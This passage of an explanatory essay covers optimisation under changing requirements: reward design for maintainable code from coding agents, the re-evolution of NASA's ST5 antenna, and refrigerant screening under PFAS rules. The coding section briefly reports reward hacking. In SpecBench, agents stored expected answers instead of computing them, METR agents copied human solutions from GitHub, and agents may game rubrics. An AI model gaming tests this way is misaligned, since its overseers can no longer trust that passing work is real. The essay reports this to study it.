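In both studies an agent, not a person, makes the later change. Patel and colleagues left out people because recruiting enough developers was impractical. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which compares closely matched versions of code, offers some evidence that the principles that make code easier for people to maintain also help agents. It leaves open whether the benefit builds up over many changes.

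The evidence also lags behind the latest models. METR tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5. SlopCodeBench covers four Claude models up to Opus 4.7, six GPT models up to GPT 5.5, Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and MiniMax M2.7. None of the four studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any of Google's Gemini models. METR's results suggest that code quality can improve from one model to the next, so the 24-point gap it found may be out of date.

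### Putting maintainability into the reward

A developer who wants agents to write maintainable code has to choose what to reward. Complexity metrics are the quickest to calculate, taking a program only seconds, but they are also the least promising option. They did not predict later failure in CodeThread or SWE-Maintain, and erosion barely predicted it in SlopCodeBench. An agent could also satisfy them without improving the code. In the earlier example, cutting the large function into three pieces at arbitrary points would bring each piece below the threshold and reduce erosion from 0.5 to zero.

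Reviewers' judgements cover more. Dong and colleagues, most of them at Xiaomi, trained an agent to act as the reviewer. It inspects all the attempts at a task together, with the project and the test results, and can run further checks. It ranks the attempts that pass by five criteria: whether the approach suits the problem, how precise the change is, how small it is, whether it has side effects, and whether it fits the style of the project. Each passing attempt then gets a factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and its influence on training becomes

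$$A_i^\star = (1-\bar R)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average factor among the passing attempts. Suppose the four passing attempts out of eight receive factors of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Their influences change from 0.5 each to 0.67, 0.67, 0.40 and 0.27, which still add up to 2. Failed attempts keep their influence of −0.5. Quality therefore matters only among solutions that work. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, gives the same general advice to reward secondary goals only when the code is correct.

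If the program multiplied each influence by its factor without dividing by $\bar f$, the four successes would add up to 1.5 and the four failures to −2, so training would punish failure more than it rewarded success. When Dong and colleagues left out the division, the agent's attempts rapidly grew longer and its test results became unstable.

The full method, which grades quality, was compared with ordinary pass-or-fail training on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters. In the later stages of training, the graded version passed more tests on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. It also used fewer steps and less text on both DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro. So rewarding quality did not reduce correctness here, whereas the quality prompts in SlopCodeBench did.

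Whether the code became easier to change is less certain. Dong and colleagues judged its quality with a blinded rubric, and an agent trained to score well on one rubric may score well on another without writing maintainable code. The reviewer is also an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a larger model in the same family as the trained agent, so it may share the agent's blind spots. The preference for small changes is another risk, because it gives the agent a reason to add one more branch to an overgrown function when it ought to reorganise the function. SlopCodeBench measured this habit.

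Claude Opus 5, which Dong and colleagues first used as the reviewer, took about 2,000 seconds to review each group of attempts, and their own reviewer takes about 600. To guard against cheating, the reviewer also checks whether a passing solution relied on a leaked or outside answer. Solutions confirmed to have done so earn nothing. METR had encountered the same problem in 2025, when agents in several runs found the human developers' solution on GitHub.

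Pan and colleagues' results favour rewarding agents for keeping earlier tests passing. *CROCODIL* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train models to edit functions that another model has written:

$$R = 0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the code builds, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of tests for the new behaviour that pass. An edit that adds all the new behaviour but breaks half of the old tests scores 0.8, the same as one that preserves everything and adds half of the new behaviour. Old and new behaviour therefore carry equal weight. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.6 if the code already builds. A pass-or-fail reward that requires every test to pass would give all three edits zero, which is safer but gives the agent no information about how close it came.

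Rewarding agents for passing tests encourages them to satisfy the tests without doing the work the tests are meant to check. *SpecBench* (2026) studied agents that develop larger programs while working towards visible tests of individual features. Some built features that worked separately but did not share information. Others stored the expected answers in a table instead of computing them. Hiding some tests makes storing the answers much harder, but it does not help with requirements that no test covers, such as the definitions in the scheduling program.

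Rewarding code for how well later changes to it succeed would most closely match what people want. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain already contain most of what this training would need. A training program could give the code from each passing attempt to a second agent with a follow-on task, then add the second agent's success to the first agent's reward. This would train the agent that wrote the code, whereas *CROCODIL* trains the agent that makes the later change.

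The signal would take a lot of compute to collect and would be noisy. Dong and colleagues use 16 attempts per task, so four follow-on runs for each attempt would add 64 runs per task. If agents succeed about half the time, detecting an average difference of 5.5 percentage points takes roughly 1,300 runs on each kind of code. Training can average out the noise over thousands of tasks, but agents would still learn slowly from a difference that small.

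If an agent can guess the follow-on tasks, it may add the next feature before anyone asks for it, which reviewers dislike. If the same model always makes the follow-on change, the first agent may learn to write code that suits that model but is hard for everyone else to understand. Developers could reduce both problems by drawing unpredictable tasks from real project histories, using several models for the later changes, and having human maintainers make some of them.

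## A spacecraft antenna redesigned after its orbit changed

The developers in the coding studies wanted maintainable code all along, whether or not anyone measured it, but in NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, the requirements for a radio antenna changed after engineers had designed one that met them. ST5's three satellites, each about 25 kg, flew together in 2006 to test new technology and measure the Earth's magnetic field. The engineers had used an evolutionary algorithm to design the antenna, and had to run it again when the mission's planned orbit changed.

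### What the first antenna had to do

NASA planned an elongated orbit reaching about 35,000 km above the Earth, from which the satellites would communicate with a dish 34 m across. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements:

- The gain had to be at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, all the way round.
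- The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) had to be below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 MHz and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency of about 7,209 MHz.
- The antenna had to weigh less than 165 g and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across.

Gain compares the antenna's signal in one direction with that of an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At 0 dBic the two signals are equally strong, and at −5 dBic the real antenna sends about a third as much power that way. VSWR measures how well the antenna's impedance matches that of its cable, in this case 50 ohms. A perfect match has a VSWR of 1. At 1.2 the antenna reflects 0.8% of the power, and at 1.5 it reflects 4%.

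The mission also had a "desired" pattern, with gain rising from 0 dBic at 40 degrees to 4 dBic at 90. A contractor at New Mexico State University hand-designed a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound like a corkscrew. It came closer to the desired pattern but did not strictly meet the required one, and the mission managers accepted it anyway. The evolutionary team, working separately, aimed only at the required pattern.

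### How the algorithm built and scored antennas

Each candidate in the main algorithm was a short list of drawing commands. One command added a straight wire of a given length, and three others turned the direction of the next wire about the x, y or z axis. The list could split, which gave the antenna a branch. The commands described a single arm, and the program made three copies of it, rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees around a shared feed wire. The algorithm kept a population of 200 such lists and bred new ones from those with the lowest score:

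$$F = v_r'\,v_t' \times \Big(1 + 0.1\sum_{\theta,\phi}\max(0,\;0.5 - g_{\theta\phi})\Big) \times (1 + 0.1\,n)$$

Here $v_r'$ and $v_t'$ are the adjusted VSWRs for receiving and transmitting. If a VSWR exceeded 1.25 for receiving or 1.15 for transmitting, the program added twice the excess to it. The program counted any VSWR below 1.1 as 1.1, since a better match was not worth pursuing. It sampled the gain $g_{\theta\phi}$ every 5 degrees, from 40 to 90 degrees off the axis and all the way round it, and $n$ is the number of samples with a gain below about 0 dBic.

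Suppose an antenna has a VSWR of 1.3 for receiving and 1.2 for transmitting, and a gain of −0.5 dBic in ten of the sampled directions. The penalties raise the VSWR values to 1.4 and 1.3, whose product is 1.82. The ten weak directions double the score through the second factor and again through the third, so $F$ is 7.28, compared with a lowest possible score of 1.21. Because the factors multiply, the score fell most when the algorithm corrected whichever factor was proportionally worst.

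Because a bent wire never matches its drawing exactly, the program simulated each antenna several times with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. Lohn and colleagues found that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from this algorithm and the best from a second one that did not allow branches. The branching antenna met the gain requirement in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its measured VSWR was slightly too high, which they attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They estimated that the branching antenna had taken three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix.

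### A launch that never became available

ST5 was to launch as a secondary payload, sharing a rocket with a larger one, but no such launch was available in time (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004, *Space Technology 5*). In March 2004 NASA approved a new plan to launch the satellites on their own small Pegasus rocket. Pegasus could not reach the original orbit, so the team chose a polar orbit ranging from 300 km to 4,500 km in altitude. By then the project was two years past its critical design review, when a spacecraft's design is normally settled, and its engineers wanted to change as little hardware as possible.

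In the new orbit, a ground station could appear close to an antenna's axis, the direction engineers call zenith or overhead. The mission therefore added a requirement for a gain of at least −5 dBic from 0 to 40 degrees off this axis, and kept the existing requirement for 40 to 80 degrees.

The helix had a sharp dip in gain overhead. It could still work with the 34 m dishes of NASA's Deep Space Network, because the satellites would be much closer and the network transmits at high power. But the network's schedule suited long, infrequent contacts with planetary probes, and ST5 now needed short, frequent ones. The station with the best view of the new orbit, at McMurdo in Antarctica, had a 10 m dish, and the helix could not perform acceptably with that dish.

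By the inverse-square law, a signal sent from 4,500 km arrives roughly 60 times as strong as one sent from 35,000 km, a gain of 18 dB. A 10 m dish collects about a twelfth as much of the signal as a 34 m dish, a loss of 11 dB. The net gain is about 7 dB, ignoring any difference in the receivers, and a deep dip in the antenna's gain overhead can easily cancel it.

### Why a new fitness function was not enough

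No antenna made of four identical arms could meet the new requirement, because the arms' fields cancel directly overhead. Suppose the first arm produces a field there with horizontal components $(a, b)$. The arms rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees produce $(-b, a)$, $(-a, -b)$ and $(b, -a)$. All four share one feed, so their fields are in step and add up to zero. Changing the shape of the arms changes $a$ and $b$, but the sum is still zero. Adding vertical wires does not help, because a wire radiates nothing along its own length.

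If the engineers had changed only the fitness function, no antenna the algorithm could produce would have met the new requirements, and it would have returned the least bad one, with a hole overhead in its radiation pattern. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes optimisers that sacrifice an omitted attribute to raise their score. Here the engineers had ruled out overhead gain before optimisation began, when they chose a symmetric shape.

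Linden, Hornby and colleagues therefore had the program build antennas with a single arm. They also made a change unrelated to the new orbit, forbidding branches because they had found it hard to make branching antennas precisely enough. Anyone soldering the wires would have preferred an unbranched antenna from the start, but the team learned how much this mattered only by building a branched one. The ban probably reduced performance very little, since *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) reports that the best antennas with and without branches had performed very similarly.

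The revised score is again a product of three factors. The VSWR factor stayed the same. The gain factor became a weighted sum of penalties, with a target $T$ and a lower level $O$ for each angle:

$$p(g) = \begin{cases} 0 & g \ge T \\ T - g & O \le g < T \\ (T - O) + 3\,(O - g) & g < O \end{cases}$$

| Angle from the axis | Required gain (dBic) | $T$ | $O$ | Weight, receiving | Weight, transmitting |
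|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35° | −5 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 40–80° | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0–4.0 |
| 85–90° | none | −3 | −5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

At the transmitting frequency, a gain of −5 dBic overhead just meets the requirement but still receives a penalty of $17 \times 0.4 = 6.8$. The same gain at 70 degrees, where the weight is 4, receives a penalty of 68. The algorithm therefore favoured antennas that exceeded the requirement at every angle, but gave priority to the middle angles.

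The third factor had counted the directions in which the gain was weak. Linden and colleagues replaced it with a measure of smoothness, which takes the standard deviation of the gain around the antenna at each angle from the axis. They wanted uniform gain because the satellite would spin, turning every side of the antenna towards a ground station within a few seconds, and an uneven pattern would make the signal rise and fall. They give the spin rate as about 40 revolutions per minute, while Carlisle and colleagues give it as about 20.

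The satellites were going to spin in the old orbit too, so uniform gain was already desirable. The four-armed antenna probably provided it without anyone having to specify it, because its pattern repeated every quarter turn. Lohn and colleagues had listed the pattern's small ripples among the antenna's advantages. A single arm lacks that symmetry, so the team had to add smoothness to the score.

Taken literally, the published description of the new score would give the best possible score to a straight vertical wire, which has no gain overhead. The wire's gain is the same all the way round, so its standard deviations are zero, and so is the product of the three factors. The 2003 formulas avoid this by adding each penalty to 1. The revised program presumably did something similar, since it produced a bent wire with good gain overhead.

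### Less than a month to a new antenna

Linden and colleagues modified the program and evolved ST5-33-142-7, the antenna that flew, in less than a month. Tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that it met the revised requirements. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2005) report in *Evolution, Re-evolution, and Prototype of an X-Band Antenna* that the team designed and prototyped two new antennas within that month, and that both performed acceptably.

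Each satellite carries one antenna on top and one underneath. Linden and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite and reported their efficiency, the share of the transmitter's power that the antennas send out as radio waves.

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency | Power radiated from 1.5 W |
|---|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% | 0.57 W |
| One helix and one evolved | 80% | 1.20 W |
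| Two evolved | 93% | 1.40 W |

The last column was calculated by simple multiplication and ignores losses before the signal reaches the antennas. Two evolved antennas radiate about 2.4 times as much power as two helices. The satellites flew with the pair in the middle row. In *Space Technology 5*, Carlisle and Webb describe a south-facing helix and a north-facing evolved antenna on each satellite, and report that the evolved antennas performed very well throughout the three-month mission. The measured patterns that Linden and colleagues published come from ST5-104.33, not the evolved antenna that flew, so the flight design's efficiency may not have been exactly the same.

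The figures do not show that evolution produces better antennas than people do. The contractor had designed the helix for the old orbit and might have narrowed the gap by redesigning it for the new one. The helix also needed a matching network, a circuit between the cable and the wires. Carlisle and colleagues attribute the evolved antenna's efficiency to not needing one, but a person could also have chosen a design without one. Lohn, Hornby and Linden gave differing accounts of the original contest. In 2008 they called the first evolved antennas comparable to the helix, but in 2011 they wrote that both had outperformed it.

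### What the month depended on

The abstract of the 2011 paper, Hornby, Lohn and Linden's *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, attributes the speed of the redesign to adjusting the fitness function. The engineers also had to change the shapes, because the old ones could not have met the requirement under any fitness function. They had to know why the overhead signal vanished before they could choose shapes that would prevent this.

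They also had a program ready. According to a NASA release that SpaceNews published, NASA scientists had spent two years developing it, and it ran on 120 personal computers. It produced the first design in about 10 hours. A team without such a program would need far longer than a month.

A full simulation would have been slow because the satellite is 13 to 15 wavelengths across, so the algorithm used a faster, cruder one that treated the top of the satellite as an infinite flat metal plate. The engineers then checked the most promising antennas on a plate of the right size and shape. They had reason to trust this procedure because they had already used it to build antennas, which they then measured.

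The evolved antenna was cheap to prototype because it was a bent wire soldered directly to a connector above a plain aluminium plate, while the helix needed a printed circuit board and several other components. If a prototype had not performed as simulated, the team could have made another.

Finally, little else depended on the antenna's shape. The frequencies, impedance and mounting position stayed the same. The first antenna was still in qualification tests when the orbit changed, and nobody had built the units that would fly. If those units had already been on the satellites, replacing them would have taken much more work than the month of design. The mission had planned to use evolved antennas on only one or two satellites, as a backup and a demonstration. Because they could be redesigned quickly, Carlisle and colleagues decided to put them on all three and give them equal use.

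### Starting again or starting from old designs

When a limit changes, engineers should first check whether the old design still complies. If the limit has only become tighter, an old optimum that still complies remains the best design, because the change has only ruled out alternatives. If the limit has loosened, the old design still complies, but a better one may now be possible.

If the old design fails, the simplest option is to start again from random designs. Linden and colleagues describe new runs of a modified program and do not mention including old antennas among the starting designs. They reused the software, the simulator and what they had learned.

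A warm start begins the new search from old designs. It saves time when the new optimum is close to the old one, but it can leave the search stuck if the best design is now of a different kind. Suppose designs fall into two families, A and B, and higher scores are better. Under the old rule, the best design in A scored 10 and the best in B scored 9. A new rule cuts A's best score to 6 and leaves B's at 9. A warm start from the old optimum stays in A and reaches 6 after 50 simulations. A fresh search takes 200 simulations and finds B's best design one time in three. Six fresh searches take 1,200 simulations and have a $1 - (2/3)^6$, or 91%, chance of finding it at least once.

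Engineers could reasonably do both, because the warm start adds only 50 simulations and gives them a usable design early. If they use a genetic algorithm, they can mix old and random designs in one population. The random designs are important because a population at the end of a run is mostly near-copies, and breeding those produces more near-copies.

The antenna work cannot show which approach is faster, because the team redesigned the ST5 antenna only once, using one approach. For the original antenna, Lohn and colleagues did not compare their two algorithms or repeat their runs to measure how much the results varied by chance. Linden and colleagues used warm starts on another project, an antenna for a NASA communications satellite called TDRS-C. They ran about 150 evolutionary searches of up to 50,000 simulations each, then tried to improve the best antenna from each search with up to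 100,000 more. They ran another 100,000 simulations on each of the best 23. Most of these antennas came very close to the specification, and one exceeded it. The team then tuned that antenna with a second, more accurate simulator, which changed the problem slightly.

The requirements stayed fixed throughout, and nobody ran fresh searches with the same number of simulations for comparison. A proper test would apply changes of different sizes to the same problem, give both methods equal computing time and repeat each run many times.

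The benefit of starting from an old solution is easier to predict for models made of linear equations and limits, such as the energy planners'. When only a limit changes, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for these models, can resume from the old optimum and often needs only a few more steps. Interior-point methods usually benefit less because they move through the middle of the feasible set, while the old optimum lies on its edge.

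### Searching an archive

An optimiser evaluates far more designs than its users see. The ST5 program evaluated millions of antennas before the team settled on one. If engineers save these designs, they can search them for one that meets a new limit before running the optimiser again. Energy planners can search the near-optimal sets they compute in the same way.

An archive of earlier designs is useful only if it records the quantity that the new rule limits. The first ST5 fitness function sampled gain from 40 to 90 degrees, so a list of designs and scores would not have included gain directly overhead. The engineers would have had to simulate every saved antenna again, unless they had stored each antenna's whole gain pattern from the start. Storing the pattern at two frequencies, with one sample every 5 degrees, would take about 2,700 numbers per antenna, or roughly 11 gigabytes for a million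 antennas.

Even a complete archive of the first runs would not have included an antenna that worked overhead, because every design had four identical arms. Engineers who expect requirements to change therefore have a reason to save good designs of several different shapes, including some that scored far below the winner.

### Shadow prices and margins for a tie rod

A tie rod, a straight bar that holds two parts together by pulling on them, is simple enough to show how far an old answer can predict a new one. The rod carries a force $P$ of 30 kN, and a rule limits its stress to $\sigma$. The lightest rod that complies has a cross-section of

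$$A = \frac{P}{\sigma}$$

At a limit of 250 MPa (250 newtons per square millimetre), $A$ is $30{,}000/250 = 120$ mm². If a new rule lowers the limit to 150 MPa, the rod needs 200 mm².

The shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the best possible objective changes as the limit moves. Many optimisers calculate it along with the solution. For the rod it is the slope of the formula above:

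$$\left|\frac{dA}{d\sigma}\right| = \frac{P}{\sigma^2} = \frac{30{,}000}{250^2} = 0.48 \text{ mm}^2 \text{ per MPa}$$

Each megapascal the rule removes should therefore require another 0.48 mm² of metal. The table compares this prediction with the area the rod actually needs.

| New limit (MPa) | Predicted area (mm²) | Area needed (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 124.8 | 125 |
| 200 | 144 | 150 |
| 150 | 168 | 200 |

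The prediction is very accurate for a small change in the limit but dangerous for a large one. A rod of 168 mm² would carry a stress of 179 MPa, 19% above the new limit. The error arises because the shadow price rises as the limit falls. In a warm start guided by shadow prices, an engineer can recalculate the price at each new area and step again, which gives 168, then 195, then 199.9 mm².

A shadow price of zero is easy to misread, because the limit can still matter if it changes enough. Suppose the rod needs a cross-section of at least 130 mm² to take a screw thread. At that size its stress is 231 MPa, so a slight change to the 250 MPa stress limit doesn't affect the design, and the limit's shadow price is zero. If the limit falls below 231 MPa, the rod must be thicker. The optimiser can't report any shadow price for a requirement that is missing from the problem, as overhead gain was for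 ST5.

Shadow prices are still useful before anything changes, because they show which limits the design is most sensitive to. An engineer can then watch for changes to those limits or build in a margin against them.

A margin is extra capacity that the present rule does not require. If the engineer gives the rod 20% more area than necessary, or 144 mm², it complies with any limit down to $30{,}000/144 = 208$ MPa, but not with a limit of 150 MPa. To prepare for that limit she would need a 67% margin, and every rod would carry the extra metal whether or not the rule ever changed.

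The ST5 program also had a margin, with a target gain of 0.5 dBic against a requirement of 0, to allow for errors in the simulation. For TDRS-C, Linden and colleagues aimed a quarter of a decibel above two gain requirements for the same reason. But a margin protects only the quantity it applies to, so the extra half decibel at 40 to 80 degrees did not help overhead. After the orbit changed, the useful margin was in the link to the Deep Space Network, which was strong largely because of the lower altitude.

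A design that meets several sets of requirements at once has another kind of margin. The TDRS-C specification called for two types of antenna element, one that only received and one that also transmitted. The team evolved a single element that met the requirements for both, which simplified the antenna and its testing. Similarly, a rod that must be legal in two countries has to be sized for the lower of the two stress limits.

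Whether a margin is worthwhile depends on its cost and on the changes it would cover. Suppose the extra 24 mm² costs €2 per rod and replacing a rod in service costs €100. The margin pays for itself on average if there is more than a 2% chance that the limit will fall below 250 MPa but no lower than 208 MPa. The margin would not help with a larger fall, because the thicker rod would need replacing too. If the new limit would come from a law that nobody has drafted, the engineer may have no good basis for estimating that chance.

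## Repeating the search for refrigerants as environmental law changes

International environmental agreements have twice forced makers of refrigerators and air conditioners to give up good refrigerants, and the EU is preparing a restriction that could remove more. The proposed wording is public, so chemists can check which refrigerants it would exclude before it becomes law.

A refrigerant moves heat by evaporating and condensing. It absorbs heat as it evaporates in a coil inside a building. A compressor then raises its pressure so that it condenses in a coil outside and releases the heat. Few substances do this well at ordinary temperatures.

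### What each requirement excluded

| Requirement | Fluids it excluded | Fluids that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity and flammability, around 1930 | Ammonia, sulphur dioxide and hydrocarbons, mainly in homes | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) |
| No harm to the ozone layer, Montreal Protocol of 1987 | CFCs, and later hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) such as R-22 | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as R-134a and the blend R-410A |
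| Low warming effect, Kigali Amendment of 2016 and EU F-gas Regulation of 2024 | HFCs with a strong warming effect | Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) such as R-1234yf, and again ammonia, propane and carbon dioxide |
| Little persistent pollution, EU proposal of 2023 | R-134a and many HFOs, if adopted | Not settled |

HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer. But according to *Assessment of Low Global Warming Potential Refrigerants for Drop-In Replacement* (Albà, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2021), they can warm the climate thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide. The usual measure is global warming potential (GWP), the warming from a kilogram of gas over 100 years divided by the warming from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. R-410A has a GWP of 1,924. According to *Thermodynamic Performance Analysis and Refrigerant Evaluation of Enhanced Cascade Vapor-Injection Refrigeration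 Systems*, the Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut HFCs to 20% of a baseline by the 2040s. The EU's 2024 regulation goes further and phases out HFC sales by 2050.

Nobody around 1930 knew that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, so the engineers who chose them solved the problem as it then stood. HFCs are a less clear case, because at least some experts wanted low warming from the start, although no law yet set a limit on it. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* describes a 1987 study in which McLinden and Didion listed criteria for refrigerants, including no contribution to ozone depletion, smog or greenhouse warming. They searched 860 industrial chemicals, found 51 candidates, and argued for HFCs and HCFCs with one or two carbon atoms. Manufacturers introduced HFCs in the 1990s.

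### From 60 million structures to 27 fluids

Thirty years later McLinden took part in a much larger search at NIST, the US standards institute. McLinden, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants*, looked for every pure fluid that could replace R-410A in small air conditioners. They judged performance by two quantities:

$$\text{COP} = \frac{h_1 - h_4}{h_2 - h_1}, \qquad Q_{\text{vol}} = \frac{h_1 - h_4}{v_1}$$

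Here $h_4$ and $h_1$ are the refrigerant's enthalpy (its heat content per kilogram) before and after it evaporates, $h_2$ is its enthalpy after compression, and $v_1$ is the volume of a kilogram of vapour entering the compressor. The coefficient of performance (COP) measures efficiency. If each kilogram absorbs 160 kJ indoors and the compressor adds 30 kJ, the COP is 5.3. $Q_{\text{vol}}$ is the cooling per cubic metre of vapour, and a fluid with a low $Q_{\text{vol}}$ needs a bigger compressor.

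The search started from PubChem, a public database of over 60 million chemical structures, and applied these filters:

1. At most 18 atoms, all of them carbon, hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine, bromine, oxygen, nitrogen or sulphur. This left 184,000 molecules.
2. A GWP below 1,000 and a critical temperature between 320 and 420 K (47 to 147 °C). Above its critical temperature, no pressure can turn a gas into a liquid. This left 138.
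3. Chemical stability, low toxicity, a COP above 5 and at least a third of R-410A's capacity. The final list has 27 fluids.

McLinden and colleagues added six of the 27 for completeness, although these had failed a filter. Carbon dioxide, for example, failed because its critical temperature is too low for the ordinary cycle.

PubChem lacks the necessary measurements for most molecules, so the researchers estimated them from each molecule's structure. Their GWP estimates were typically wrong by a factor of three, which hardly matters when the estimate is 1 and the limit is 1,000. Toxicity was harder to estimate. Software from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rated perfluoroisobutene, an extremely poisonous gas, as less dangerous than R-134a, so the researchers gave up on automatic screening and read the toxicity literature on the few remaining candidates.

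The researchers had already searched the database once with stricter limits. They started with 56,203 molecules of up to 15 atoms, and a GWP limit of 200 left 52,565. Automatic filters for toxicity and flammability left 20,277, and the remaining checks left about a dozen. For the second search they removed both safety filters and relaxed the GWP limit, because a flammable fluid might be acceptable in some equipment or as part of a blend.

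The GWP limit removed only 6% of the molecules in the first search, because most small molecules break down quickly in air. It is hard to find one that also condenses at the right temperature, stays stable inside the machine and isn't toxic.

| Fluid | GWP | Efficiency compared with R-410A | Capacity compared with R-410A | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | below 1 | +5.5% | 75% | Toxic, mildly flammable |
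| R-32 | 677 | +3.8% | 108% | Mildly flammable, higher GWP |
| Propene | 2 | +3.3% | 69% | Flammable |
| Propane | 3 | +1.4% | 57% | Flammable |
| R-1123 | 3 | −4.4% | 105% | Can be unstable |
| R-1234yf | below 1 | −4.6% | 41% | Low capacity, mildly flammable |
| R-1225ye(Z) | below 1 | −7.8% | 27% | Harmful in long exposure |
| Carbon dioxide | 1 | not simulated | not simulated | Very high pressure |

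The best trade-offs depended on how realistic the simulation was. In an idealised cycle, efficiency fell as capacity rose, which seemed to force a choice between an efficient system and a compact one. A more detailed model included the pressure lost in the coils, which lowers efficiency most for low-capacity fluids. In that model, efficiency peaked at about 60–110% of R-410A's capacity, a range with few candidates.

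McLinden and colleagues concluded that every fluid with good efficiency and low toxicity was at least slightly flammable. NIST (2017) asked how safety codes should change to allow such fluids. The requirement that refrigerants be nonflammable, which had sidelined propane around 1930, was now open to revision.

### Which of the 27 a PFAS restriction would remove

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a family of more than 10,000 fluorinated chemicals, many of which barely degrade in the environment. The EU proposal covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated methyl ($\text{CF}_3$) or methylene ($\text{CF}_2$) carbon atom that has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached, according to Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026). A chemist can check this from a structural formula without measuring anything.

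Applied literally to the 27 fluids, it removes eight:

- five with a $\text{CF}_3$ group next to a double or triple bond: R-1234yf, R-1234ze(E), R-1243zf, R-1225ye(Z) and trifluoropropyne
- R-E143a, trifluoromethanethiol and tetrafluorodioxole.

The true number may be smaller, because the proposal excludes a few subgroups that degrade completely. A lawyer would need to check R-E143a and the dioxole against those exclusions, because in both compounds the fluorinated carbon is attached to oxygen.

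The eight fluids that the restriction would rule out are all less efficient than R-410A in the detailed simulations, and seven have less than half its capacity. The eight fluids that are more efficient than R-410A would all remain. The restriction would mainly remove the option of low warming with only mild flammability, the combination that makes R-1234yf attractive despite its modest performance.

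A restriction on fluids with a $\text{CF}_3$ group would affect blends more. Engineers make a flammable fluid safer by mixing in a nonflammable one with a higher GWP, and McLinden and colleagues estimate that this can give a nonflammable blend with a GWP of around 500. But R-134a and R-125, the flame-suppressing half of R-410A, both have a $\text{CF}_3$ group.

### A search by machine learning

McLinden and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find a better pure fluid than those on their list. Goldszal, Calanzone and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models*, searched beyond known molecules with Refgen, a language model that writes chemical structures as strings of text. They trained it on about 37 million such strings, then used reinforcement learning to favour molecules with a high reward:

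$$R = D\,\big(0.40\,R_{\text{perf}} + 0.40\,R_{T} + 0.10\,R_{\text{size}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{GWP}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{flam}}\big)$$

$D$ rewards variety. Of the other terms, one scores efficiency and capacity together, and the rest score critical temperature, size, global warming potential (GWP) and flammability. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a molecule that scores 0 on GWP can still get 95% of the full reward. The trained model's molecules had a median GWP of 13, while the researchers wanted less than 10, a limit stricter than any existing regulation. They enforced it afterwards with a filter, along with limits on flammability, efficiency and critical temperature.

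Goldszal and colleagues did not include the PFAS definition in the reward, although they warn in their introduction that many HFOs are PFAS. When they checked at the end, only about 20% of the generated molecules were not PFAS. They could have built the test into the search. *Molecular Machine Learning in Chemical Process Design* (2025), a review, notes that generative models can respect constraints on molecular motifs, and the EU defines PFAS by such motifs.

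The reward also did not include toxicity or stability, though a filter removed two suspect chemical groups. Two of the examples shown in the paper have a GWP below 4 and are not PFAS, but both contain an $\text{NF}_2$ group, and some compounds with that group are explosives. Other generated molecules contain strained three-atom rings, which Goldszal and colleagues acknowledge are unstable.

Refgen generated 65,536 molecules, of which 786 distinct ones passed the filters. Generating nearly sixteen times as many raised the total only to 894. Refgen may have found most of the chemically possible molecules that pass, or its search may be too narrow to find the rest.

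Nobody has yet tested the search's candidates in a laboratory, and predictions can be far off. *Tradeoffs and Compatibilities of Chemical Properties in CpHqFrOs System* screened molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and one candidate passed with a predicted boiling point of −7 °C. Its measured boiling point is 32–34 °C, which rules it out.

### The EU proposal and the American relaxation

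Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden submitted the PFAS proposal in January 2023. One committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then assessed its risks, and another assessed its costs and benefits. In June 2026, ECHA (2026) expected the second committee's final opinion by the end of the year, and the committee adopted it on 19 November. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts the formal evaluation at almost five and a half years.

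The opinion supports a ban on PFAS as a group, with exemptions for uses where the costs of a ban to society would outweigh its benefits. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) reports that uses without a longer exemption would generally have 18 months to comply. Before any of this becomes law, the European Commission must draft the legal text and member states must vote on it.

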